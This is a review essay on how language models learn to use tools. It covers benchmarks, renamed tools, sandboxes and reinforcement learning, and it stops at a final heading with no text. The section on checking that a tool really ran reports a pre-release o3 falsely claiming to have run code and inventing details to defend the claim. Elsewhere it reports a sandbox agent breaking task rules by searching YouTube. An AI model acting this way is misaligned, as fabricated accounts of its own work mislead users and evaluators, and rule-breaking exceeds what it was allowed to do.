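In *GPT4Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested models on tools that were only described to them. The prompt listed image tools, such as one for finding the edges in a picture, with a note on when to use each and what input it needed. The researchers then fine-tuned three of the models on about 71,000 examples covering 23 of the tools, with instructions written by ChatGPT. They kept eight other tools for the final test. The table gives success rates in percent.

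| Model | 23 tools, prompt only | 23 tools, after training | 8 other tools, prompt only | 8 other tools, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8 | not trained | 91.5 | not trained |
| OPT-13B | 0.0 | 93.2 | 0.0 | 78.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 3.2 | 66.4 | 2.0 | 69.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 12.4 | 94.1 | 26.2 | 90.6 |

A description in the prompt was enough for GPT-3.5 to use a tool, but it didn't help OPT-13B, a base model from Meta. Pre-training on text that includes code and manuals therefore doesn't guarantee this ability, at least in a 13-billion-parameter model of that period. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations, was much better than LLaMA at judging whether a request needed a tool (69.2% against 20.4% on the 23 tools). Ordinary chat training seems to have taught Vicuna when to use a tool but not how, since it still named the right tool only a quarter of the time.

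After training, OPT-13B succeeded on 78.6% of requests for the eight tools it had not practised with. It had learned something general about following tool descriptions, although the new tools, like the training tools, were for images and used the same call format. The two test sets differ in difficulty because the one for the eight new tools contained only single-turn requests, which may be why GPT-3.5 scored higher on it. The scores are based on comparing the text of each call with a reference, so they don't measure whether the tool would have produced a good image.

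Of these results, GPT-3.5's 84.8% looks most like an untrained ability. The tools were probably new to it, but its post-training may have included practice with similar formats. OpenAI has not published that data. The result shows that GPT-3.5 did not need training on these particular tools, which is the weakest of the three senses of "untrained".

### Documentation compared with worked examples

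Hsieh and colleagues asked whether a model with good documentation needs any worked examples. A worked example showed a request and the full sequence of calls that solved it, whereas documentation described each tool separately. The renamed Google commands were one of six tasks. Three others had numerical scores: science questions with images (ScienceQA), maths questions about tables (TabMWP), and judging whether a statement about two photographs was true (NLVRv2). The last two, editing images and tracking objects in video, were demonstrations without scores.

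| Task | Neither | Documentation only | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 78.3% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| TabMWP | 84.1% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| NLVRv2 | 0% | 63.4% | 69.1% |
| Renamed commands (F1) | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

Only the last two rows of the last column test worked examples without documentation. The first two rows give the score of an earlier system, Chameleon, which had both examples and tool descriptions.

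Documentation helped most with the renamed commands, where ten examples could not cover 200 tools. It also raised the score of an older model, text-davinci-002, from 0.02 to 0.37, while examples alone raised it only to 0.05. The older model gained about as much from documentation as gpt-3.5-turbo did, so the benefit did not depend on the changes OpenAI made between the two models.

The scores for the commands probably understate how well the models could read a manual. The full documentation was too long for the prompt, so a keyword search picked the ten most relevant pages, and the researchers cut the text to 600 words. If the search missed the right page, the model had no way to know the new command. On the other hand, some correct answers included commands that kept their usual names, such as `ffmpeg`, which converts video. The models could know these without documentation, which explains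 part of the score.

The evidence for documentation alone is weaker on the other tasks. The gain on ScienceQA was under two points, and the researchers had added a warning to one tool's original description that its captions might be inaccurate and that the model should avoid the tool unless necessary. On NLVRv2, with no worked examples, the model gave no valid answers without documentation and scored 63.4% with it. But guessing on a true-or-false task would get about half right, and twelve worked examples did better. With only two examples, the score depended heavily on which two the researchers picked, averaging 43.1% with a standard deviation of 16 points.

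"Zero-shot" also needs a qualification, because the documentation for the image tools contained sample calls, such as one asking the question-answering tool what colour a car is. The prompts therefore included examples of the syntax, though not of a complete solution.

Hsieh and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo three recently released vision models as tools: GroundingDINO, which finds objects in a picture, Segment Anything, which traces their outlines, and XMem, which follows them through a video. When asked to replace a bench with a blue sofa, the model wrote a program that found the bench, traced it and passed the outline to an image generator. The researchers say it had "re-invented" Grounded-SAM, a popular project that combines the same tools, and suggest that this points towards automatic knowledge discovery.

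The documentation for the tracing tool included a two-line example that found a fish with GroundingDINO and passed the result to Segment Anything. It also described passing the output to other functions, including the one for replacing objects. The prompt therefore already contained most of the method that the model "re-invented". The model still had to apply the example to a new request and add the final step, which is useful but closer to following a manual than to discovering a method. The paper shows successful cases and does not report how often the model failed.

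### Learning without demonstrations

Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) asked in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* whether a model could also improve at using tools without being shown how. They gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 short descriptions of a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator. The prompt specified the format of a call but contained no worked examples.

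The model then answered training questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers fine-tuned it on its correct answers, whether or not they included tool calls. They also tested it on NQ-Open, which contains questions from Google users, and PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | TriviaQA | GSM8K | NQ-Open | PopQA |
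|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 77.5 | 63.2 | 41.1 | 31.6 |
| Tools, prompt only | 75.0 | 58.4 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| Tools, after self-training | 78.9 | 61.3 | 40.6 | 35.3 |

Without self-training, giving the model tools lowered its scores on three of the four tests. Self-training reversed most of each loss or turned it into a gain, but the only clear gain over the model without tools was 3.7 percentage points on PopQA. The prompt alone added 1.5 of those points, and self-training added the other 2.2. The small gain on TriviaQA is unreliable, because the self-trained model scored two points lower than the model without tools on a separate set of questions from the same source.

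The pattern makes sense because a search is most useful when the model doesn't know the answer, and Llama 3 already knew much of the popular trivia. Calling a tool also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, such as searching for the wrong thing.

A further experiment shows that a model can learn to call tools more often without learning to use them well. When the researchers trained the model only on correct answers that included a tool call, it went from calling a tool on 14.5% of TriviaQA questions to 67.0%, but its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.9%. On GSM8K, it went from calling a tool on 7.2% of questions to 75.2%, and its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%. In terms of the earlier formula, training had raised *P*(open) without making the calls more helpful.

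Luo and colleagues point out that the model could call the calculator correctly before they fine-tuned it on tool use. However, they started from Meta's assistant rather than a base model, so Meta's post-training may have taught it related skills. "Without demonstrations" therefore describes only what the researchers added to the model.

### Familiar tools under new names

Current models have usually had extensive tool training, so recent studies address the narrower question of whether that training carries over when the tools look different. A model might be reading a tool's description, or it might have learned to associate a name like `get_weather` with questions about rain. Renaming the tool would help distinguish the two, since a model that relied on the name would then perform worse.

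Tajdini and colleagues took 2,501 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test, and replaced every tool and argument name with a neutral one, so that `forecast(city, date)` became `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`. They left the descriptions unchanged. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.0% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba released in 2026, and from 63.7% to 61.5% for the older Qwen2.5-3B. The descriptions evidently gave both models nearly everything they needed on this test.

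Larger commercial models also cope well with altered names. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, on tools they wrote for tasks such as checking the weather. The average success rate was 97.9% with the normal tools, 93.0% when the names were unfamiliar or partly obscure, and 92.7% when the descriptions were vaguer. The seven do not include the strongest models of late 2026, so these figures probably understate what the best systems can do.

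Agents trained heavily on one interface are an exception. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in 16 simulated environments, including WebShop, an online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product by searching and clicking. The researchers renamed the actions, first with synonyms and then with meaningless symbols, but kept a description of what each action does. The AgentLM models in the table are versions of Meta's Llama 2 fine-tuned on recordings of successful runs in WebShop and similar environments.

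| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

AgentLM-14B looks like the best model in the table at the shopping task when actions have their original names, but it almost never succeeds when the names are replaced with synonyms. Case studies by Gu and colleagues show that such agents keep trying to use the old action names, which no longer exist. Tajdini and colleagues found the same collapse in performance in AgentLM-7B when they changed "search" and "click" to "find" and "press".

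The cause is probably the training rather than a general weakness of these models. Gu and colleagues also compared models before and after such training. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, training raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 4B from 7.5 to 30.5 with the original action names. With meaningless names, it scored 5 before training and 4.5 after, so the whole gain depended on the wording of the actions. The other three models they trained this way did clearly worse with meaningless names than they had before training. Qwen3-14B's score, for example, rose from 50.5 to 55 with the original names but fell from 45 to 36 with meaningless ones.

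GPT-5-mini's collapse with meaningless names is harder to explain. Synonyms hardly affected the model, and its scores in most other environments changed little. This single result could come from a general difficulty with meaningless names, or from a quirk in how the researchers renamed the two actions in WebShop.

### Misleading names and crowded tool lists

A misleading tool name can hurt performance more than a meaningless one. In another test, Tajdini and colleagues added a more expensive or slower copy of the correct tool, gave the copy the familiar name and renamed the original. The request asked for the cheaper or faster option. A version of Qwen2.5-3B trained on function calling chose and used the right tool 29.6% of the time. It succeeded 59.7% of the time when all the tools had neutral names and were in the same order. The newer Qwen3.5-4B scored 83.1% with the misleading names,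 almost as high as on the original test.

Qwen3.5-4B did much worse, at 55.3%, when it was told only to describe the tools before acting, with no mention of cost or speed. The researchers count a call to the expensive copy as an error, but a user who has expressed no preference might not. This result shows that the model doesn't reliably choose the cheaper copy without being asked, not that it misreads the descriptions.

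On RoTBench, an older test of altered tools, the same model scored 53.3% with the original names and 42.9% with neutral tool names. This drop is larger than on the Berkeley tasks, but its size is very uncertain because there were only 105 cases. At a harder level, where half of the cases had tool names shuffled so that they no longer matched their descriptions, neutral names raised the score from 32.9% to 43.3%, since a model that has learned to rely on names can be misled by them.

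Real interfaces change in less tidy ways. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) combined three changes: renamed inputs, outdated examples in the descriptions, and extra tools with overlapping purposes. When they tested each change separately on one set of dialogues, the extra tools caused most of the drop in Qwen3.5-9B's performance.

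Software could easily detect most of the failures. On 200 Berkeley tasks, the changes broke 45 calls that the model had previously got right, and all 45 became invalid or incomplete. When the researchers sent the model a list of the errors and let it try again, it corrected 33 of the calls. Overall accuracy rose from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate run, repeating the request without the errors raised accuracy only from 59% to 61%, so the error messages helped much more than the second attempt. This method would not catch a mistake like the `start_day` of 3, which is valid but wrong.

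Another simple repair is to keep a tool's old name alongside the new one. When Zheng and colleagues did this for 30 tasks with altered tools, GPT-5.4-mini got all 30 right, up from 21. It had evidently failed the other nine only because of how the tools looked.

Models had far more trouble with altered tool *results*. Average success in Zheng's test fell to 45.5% when the researchers removed, corrupted or contradicted parts of what the tool returned. Some of these tasks were close to impossible, though. A human reviewer thought the answer was even partly recoverable in only 7 of 20 cases with the most severe missing information. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tested 21 models, also found that models still struggle with failures while a tool is running and with misleading information about the tools. Larger models did not consistently do better.

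These tests give fairly good evidence that current models can use an unfamiliar tool from its description. They do not show that models can do this without training, because Alibaba trained the Qwen3.5 models to use tools and the developers of the commercial models almost certainly did the same. Like Hsieh's renamed commands, the tests also change the wording but keep the logic. A harder test would use many tools like `reserve_bay`, with conventions that contradict the usual ones, and count how often a model follows the description.

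### Checking that a tool really ran

A model can also claim to have used a tool it does not have. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned these claims, the model defended them with invented details, such as a laptop on which it said it had run the code.

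A model can invent a plausible tool result as easily as it can write a plausible call, unless the software stops it first. In Toolformer, the software interrupted the model as soon as it wrote an arrow after a call. Yang and colleagues evidently expected invented results, because their prompt told the model to use tools to observe images, "not directly imagine them".

The opposite mistake also occurs. One of the models that Tajdini and colleagues trained had to order a burger. It described the two available tools, recommended the cheaper one and asked whether to go ahead, but never called either. A reader skimming the reply could easily credit the model with knowing what to do, but the scoring software correctly recorded that it had ordered nothing.

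The only reliable way to check whether a model called a tool is to read the execution log, the record kept by the software that runs the tools. The log should include the tool's name, the arguments, the time and the exact result, which an evaluator can compare with the model's account. The visible conversation may leave out calls that ran on the provider's servers, and a model can convincingly describe a call that never happened.

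Even a genuine call may contribute little to the answer. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the model uses the calculator to add up a doctor's bill and gets the correct total of $482. But it had worked out the cost of the visit, the painkillers and the parking in its own text before the calculator replied, so the tool may have done only the final addition. Blocking the calls, as Schick and colleagues did with Toolformer, shows how much the tools improve the results overall. An evaluator can test whether a particular answer depends on a tool by replacing the tool's result with a different number and checking whether the answer changes.

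## What models do when given a general-purpose computer

A model that can follow a tool's description still needs someone to supply the tool. With a command line and an internet connection, it could install other software or write its own programs. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models such a computer and set them problems in six areas other than programming. They call the set-up LLM-in-Sandbox and report that strong models improved substantially with it "without additional training".

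### The virtual computer and its three tools

A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer, so a model's mistakes cannot damage the machine that hosts it. This one ran Linux and had internet access, a Python interpreter and a few scientific libraries, but no software for any particular subject. The model had three tools:

- `bash`, which runs any command in a terminal;
- `file_editor`, which displays, creates and changes files;
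- `finish`, which takes no inputs and ends the task.

The software ran each call in the sandbox and returned the result until the model called `finish` or reached 100 turns. The software then read the answer from a file at an agreed location.

In the published version of their system prompt, Cheng and colleagues tell the model that it "MUST write code to a file and execute it" and should not just think about the answer. They invite it to install packages, fetch external data and run simulations, and add that a more computational approach is better. The prompt had thus suggested most of the behaviour that they describe as emerging naturally from interacting with the computer. The study tests whether models can use a computer when urged to, but not whether they would explore one unprompted.

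### Gains and losses

Each model also answered the same questions without a computer. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed when it had one.

| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
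| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

The computer helped in 34 of the 42 cases. Some of the gains are too small to mean much. In chemistry, for example, Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek gained at most five correct answers out of 450. The maths test had only 30 problems, from a 2025 competition, and each model attempted them 16 times. Qwen3-Coder's 15.5-point gain on that test means it solved between four and five more problems on average.

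Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit consistently and weak ones do not. However, they define a strong model as one that did better with the sandbox than without it, so the conclusion is partly true by definition. Even the six strong models did worse with the sandbox in four cases between them. The one weak model, Qwen3-4B, was much better at maths than Qwen3-Coder when neither had a computer (46.0% against 26.0%). With the sandbox, Qwen3-4B fell to 32.5% and Qwen3-Coder rose to 41.5%. Qwen3-4B lacked skill at working on a computer, whereas Alibaba had specialised Qwen3-Coder for programming.

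Instruction following improved greatly because a program can check many of the instructions in that test. One task asked for three sentences about medieval history with exactly the same number of characters and no words in common. Language models are bad at counting characters, partly because they process tokens rather than letters. The model built its own simple tools for the task, starting with a script to count characters. It found that its first attempt had sentences of 90, 95 and 91 characters and used "the" twice. It then wrote a second program that tried every combination of sentence parts and found 363 valid sets.

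The medical questions were multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge, so they offered much less to compute, and models spent the fewest turns on them. The published prompt also forbids writing an answer such as "A" directly into a program, because the answer is supposed to come from a calculation. If the version for medical questions kept this rule, it may have made GPT-5 less likely to answer from memory, though nobody has tested this.

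Part of the improvement could also come from using more tokens. Qwen3-Coder used about 10,400 tokens per maths problem with the sandbox and 2,500 without, and a longer written solution might also have helped it. Extra length cannot explain all the gains, since Kimi K2 gained 4.2 points in maths while its token use fell from 25,700 to 14,900.

In the long-document tests, the researchers put about 100,000 tokens of text in the prompt for models without a computer, and stored the same text as files for models with a computer. Models could search the files for relevant passages, and Qwen3-Coder used an eighth as many tokens as it did without a computer. Claude scored 61.8% with the files and 60.5% without a computer. It scored 11.9% when it had a computer but the documents were in its prompt, possibly because the software limited a whole run to about 131,000 tokens, which left little room for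 work after the documents.

### Installing Java to read a chemical name

The most striking case comes from chemistry. The model had to predict properties of molecules but received only their names. A systematic chemical name encodes a structure, and specialist software can decode it, but the sandbox had no such software. Cheng and colleagues published these steps from the run:

1. On turn 1, the model installed RDKit, a chemistry toolkit for Python. It would not load, because it conflicted with the installed version of NumPy.
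2. On turn 8, the model installed Java, which another chemistry program needs.
3. On turn 12, it asked the code-hosting site GitHub for the latest version number of that program, OPSIN, which converts chemical names to structures. The reply was 2.8.0.
4. On turn 14, it installed OPSIN from a public software collection.
5. On turn 18, it ran OPSIN on a file of names and got back a structure, written as a line of text that chemistry programs can read.

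Nobody had given the model Java or OPSIN, or a description of either. When its first attempt failed, it switched to a program written in another language. This goes clearly beyond calling a listed function. But the steps end with the structure, so they show that the model got the tool working, not that it answered the question correctly.

The model was still untrained for this only in a weak sense. OPSIN is public software with public documentation, and installing packages is one of the most common command-line tasks. The model either remembered OPSIN from its training data or found it online between the published steps. The prompt also allowed it to install packages. The combination may have been new, since few people have written about switching from RDKit to OPSIN after that particular error.

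To measure how common such behaviour was, the researchers searched the models' commands for patterns such as `pip install`, which installs a package. In chemistry, the strong models used outside resources on 18.4% of turns, the highest rate for any subject. In maths, they ran substantial computations on 43.4% of turns. Across all subjects, Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many turns as the strong models (23.7 against 12.6) but did something recognisably useful on far fewer of them.

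### What "without additional training" leaves out

Cheng and colleagues did not train the models for the main comparison, but the developers already had, and by 2025 that training usually included working as an agent. Anthropic, for instance, trained Claude on the company's own shell and file-editing tools, which do the same jobs as two of the sandbox's three tools.

Two reports from the chipmaker NVIDIA are unusually specific about how much of this training a model gets. In October 2026, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, described mid-training for the Nemotron 3.5 models. A report from March, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, lists the post-training data of a related model. (These are not the Yang and colleagues who wrote *GPT4Tools*.)

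| Stage | Model | Tool-use data |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Nemotron family | almost no agent interactions |
| Mid-training | Nemotron 3.5 | over 1 million recorded agent runs, with 30 million tool calls |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | about 4.5 million examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | workplace-assistant tasks, then software repair |

The 4.5 million fine-tuning examples include 1.8 million maths solutions and 1.3 million programming solutions that call Python. Another 822,000 are conversations in which the model has to choose among several tools, and 125,000 show agents repairing software. The remaining 490,000 are tasks in a terminal. NVIDIA made 162,000 of these by converting ordinary maths problems into exercises for an agent in a virtual computer, so solving maths problems in a sandbox was a standard part of this model's training.

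Two of the seven models in the sandbox study are closely connected to Nemotron-Cascade 2's training data. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the solutions to the terminal tasks by running commands in isolated virtual computers, and a larger version of Qwen3-Coder produced software-repair runs. NVIDIA is unlikely to have used these models to generate training data for a skill they lacked. Nemotron-Cascade 2 is not itself in the study, though, and NVIDIA published its report after most of the seven models came out.

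In the mid-training report, Singhal and colleagues also tested how much the recorded agent runs matter. They trained three versions of one base model: one with no mid-training, one with mid-training on ordinary software material such as code and bug reports, and one with mid-training on the same kind of material plus agent runs. All three then had identical fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens of mostly agent data. The researchers tested them on repairing real software, using six programs to connect the model to the computer. The average scores were 48.1% with no mid-training, 49.9% with ordinary software material, and 59.8% with agent runs added.

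Training on text about software helped far less than training on records of agents working on it. Each figure comes from one training run, so differences of one or two points could be noise, but a ten-point gap is less likely to be. The gap doesn't show that the skill carries over to unfamiliar interfaces, because the recorded runs came from at least four of the six connecting programs. Without mid-training, the model still scored 48.1%, so fine-tuning alone had either taught it a good deal or brought out what it already had.

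Training a model to call functions is not enough to prepare it to work in a sandbox. *AWPO* (2025) reports that a Qwen3-4B model from the same release as Cheng's scored 71.6% on the Berkeley function-calling test before any further training. In that test, the model is given suitable functions and has to make the right call, whereas in the sandbox Qwen3-4B had to decide for itself what to do with a blank command line.

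### Practice in the sandbox

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether Qwen3-4B could learn to use the computer without training in maths, chemistry or programming. They gave it questions about encyclopedia articles, stories, news and similar texts, which they stored as files in the sandbox. Some tasks split a long text into several files, and others included irrelevant files. They trained the model by reinforcement learning and rewarded only its final answer. Training lasted 150 updates, each based on eight attempts at each of eight tasks, for a total of 9,600 attempts.

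| Subject | Text only, before | Sandbox, before | Text only, after | Sandbox, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 46.0 | 32.5 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| Physics | 22.9 | 25.6 | 23.0 | 30.3 |
| Chemistry | 56.4 | 49.3 | 57.8 | 63.3 |
| Biomedicine | 10.2 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| Long documents | 8.6 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Following instructions | 33.7 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 38.7 |

Using the sandbox lowered the model's scores in four of six subjects before training and raised them in all six afterwards. A control model practised on the same questions without the sandbox, and its maths score in the sandbox hardly changed (33.1%), so the improvement came from practising with it.

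Most of the 20.8-point gain in sandbox maths came from the model becoming able to use skills it already had. Before training, it could solve 46% of the problems in plain text, but using the sandbox lowered its score. After training, it scored only 2.3 points higher with the sandbox than in plain text, a difference of less than one of the 30 problems.

The model's behaviour supports this reading. After training, its average run fell from 23.7 turns to 7.0, and the share of turns with a substantial computation rose from 2.9% to 7.2%. Multiplying the two figures gives about 0.7 substantial computations per task before training and 0.5 after, so the share rose because the model wasted far fewer turns. Cheng and colleagues instead present the change as greater use of the computer's capabilities.

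The choice of practice tasks also mattered. The maths score in the sandbox rose to only 37.7% when the researchers put the same texts in the prompt instead of in files, and to 36.5% after practice on repairing software, which also lowered the physics score. Qwen3-Coder, which was already good at this kind of work, gained 12.2 points on long documents from the file-based training, but its other scores changed by three points or less, and two of them fell.

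The researchers call the training data non-agentic, and the questions were ordinary reading tasks, but the model practised thousands of times with the same three tools it later had in the test. The result shows that skill at using a computer can transfer from reading to maths, but not that a model can use a computer well without practising on one. Qwen3-4B's scores before training suggest that some models cannot.

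### Tool use learned from rewards

A model fine-tuned on correct tool calls could be imitating them. In *Tool Zero*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with reinforcement learning alone. The prompt described the available tools and the format of a call, and the models had to learn to use the tools by trial and error.

For each request, the model wrote eight responses and the software gave each a reward. The training method compares each response with the others in its group:

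advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. If one response earns 1 and the other seven earn 0, that response has an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that request. The method can therefore only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally.

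To get started, Zeng and colleagues gave partial credit. The early reward was

−0.5 + (share of the correct call's elements that the response contains).

In one example, a user asks the model to translate Python code into JavaScript. The correct tool converts code, but the model might choose the tool for translating human languages and still fill in "JavaScript" correctly. It would then match three of five elements and earn −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1. During training, the reward gradually changed to a strict one that mostly required an exact match, with the transition centred on the 25th update. A separate reward checked the format throughout.

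The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.2% on the Berkeley test. Alibaba's own assistant, built on the same base model but not trained only for calling tools, scored 53.7%. About 5% of the tools in the Berkeley test also appeared in the training data, so the model had not simply memorised them, but the overlap was 47% on another of the five tests.

The training "by reward alone" still relied on examples of correct behaviour. The software calculated each reward by comparing the model's response with a correct call from a prepared dataset, which covered more than 25,000 tools. The model received these rewards but never saw the correct calls. *Tool-R0* (2026), by contrast, trains models to call tools with no prepared data.

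Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning brings out reasoning that fine-tuning does not. Their direct evidence is shaky, because the paper gives the Berkeley score of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B assistant as both 58.4% and 39.0%. The 58.4% figure is identical to the score of a model built on Meta's Llama. If 39.0% is correct, reinforcement learning is far ahead, but if 58.4% is correct, the basic version of the method leads by only 1.5 points.

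Starting from the base model also worked slightly better than starting from Alibaba's assistant (65.2% against 63.5%), so a model can learn to call tools without being post-trained first. The base model must have been able to produce at least partly correct calls, or the rewards would have had nothing to strengthen. The paper gives no score for the base model before training, so how well it could do this is unknown.

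Reinforcement learning can also extend what an agent can do. Zhai (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, compared agents before and after training, giving them many attempts at each task. The trained agent's lead grew as the number of attempts increased. If training had only made existing abilities more reliable, the untrained agent should have caught up. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve.

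### Newer models

The seven models in the sandbox comparison date from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it exactly with the models of late 2026. The closest study, *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, June 2026), tested whether agents that can process only text and images could answer questions about audio and video. The agents had a computer with internet access, common media software and permission to install more.

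For one question, the agent had to find the distance between a campus and a sports facility, given a photograph of the campus sign and a recording about the facility. It recognised Baylor University on the sign. It then tried one speech-recognition program, which could not transcribe the recording, and installed another, Whisper. The transcript mentioned a gym in Plano, Texas, and the agent calculated the correct distance, 169 kilometres. Before reaching the answer, it had also tried to find the recording on YouTube, which the researchers marked as breaking the rules.

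On OmniGAIA, the test that includes this question, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% at its highest reasoning setting. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which processes sound and video directly, scored 66.1%. The agents could search the web, which probably helped because many of the questions need outside facts. On a test of long videos, Gemini scored 69% and GPT-5.4 scored 57%. Success was consistently linked with transcribing sound and extracting images from video, but not with writing scripts, which agents often did.

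Chen and colleagues also set 50 harder practical tasks, such as editing a video to a specification. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, scored 24%.

Other studies from 2026 gave newer models a narrower set of tools and found the same mixture of large gains and occasional losses. *MathConstraint* (2026) let models run Python on difficult combinatorial problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 18.5% to 70.5%. Grok 4.20 used the Z3 solver in 44% of its Python calls, while Claude Sonnet mostly tried possibilities one by one. Such stable preferences seem to come more from each model's training than from free exploration.

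In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), access to a scientific simulator raised the scores of five models from Anthropic and OpenAI by 15 to 41.5 points. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell by 17 points because it ran out of steps before answering. When the researchers removed the extra navigation the set-up required, the model scored higher than it had without the simulator. Gemini 3 Flash's failure resembles Qwen3-4B's wandering in the sandbox, so this kind of problem is not confined to very small or old models.

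An agent that uses a tool and gets the right answer may not have needed the tool. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined two agents that process images with tools. Of the problems that the first agent solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one tool-free set-up. For the second agent, the figure was 96.0%. Trying several tool-free set-ups makes it more likely that one will succeed, but the tools still let the agents solve few additional problems.

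Small models can still benefit from a tool if it gives them the information they need. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (October 2026) tested tools that help an agent find the relevant part of a program. These tools raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 11.4% to 21.4%, but that of a 32-billion-parameter model only from 28.9% to 31.4%. Several of the models may have memorised parts of the test, which makes the comparison between sizes less certain. The paper also tested placebo tools that looked the same but returned random results. The real tools did better than the placebo for eight of the nine models, so the benefit came from the information and not from having more tools to call. The placebo made two of the small models worse, evidently because they relied on the random results.

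## Models trained only on old text as a test of generalisation

The agents in the sandbox comparisons had almost certainly seen large amounts of code and many software manuals in pre-training, and their developers had usually also trained them to use tools. Such models can't show whether a language model could learn to program if its training data contained nothing related. Deleting the code from a modern dataset would not fully solve the problem, because ordinary web pages also discuss software and a filter would miss some of them.

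Vintage models are trained on text filtered by date. People began writing programs for electronic computers in the 1940s, and the programming language Python came out in 1991, so training text from before 1931 contains no Python, software manuals or tool calls, except where later text has slipped in.

Old text still contains material that helps with programming. Algebra textbooks write functions as *f*(*x*), books on secret writing explain ciphers, and many of Python's keywords, such as `return`, `if` and `for`, are English words. A vintage model is therefore "untrained" in the strong sense on code, but not on the arithmetic and logic that code relies on.

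### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because American works up to then are out of copyright.

They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests overall, although the two are similar at basic language understanding and numeracy. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge.

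The twin controls for size and computation, but not for the quality of the text. All of talkie's training data came from scans of printed pages, and the software that turns scans into text makes many mistakes. One sentence from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* begins "J)ecause of the great Lion". In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Some of the difference between talkie and its twin therefore comes from garbled text rather than the age of the text.

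The wording of a test can also put a vintage model at a disadvantage. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913. (This is not the Luo group that studied self-training.) They took a standard test of everyday common sense, removed the questions about modern life, and had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the others in the style of the 1800s, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. With the new wording, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie's accuracy hardly changed (51.2% and 52.3%), so modern wording doesn't seem to have lowered its score.

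Levine and colleagues hoped to release, in the summer of 2026, a vintage model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026) still described talkie as one of the largest vintage models, and nothing larger seems to have appeared since.

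### Learning Python from the prompt

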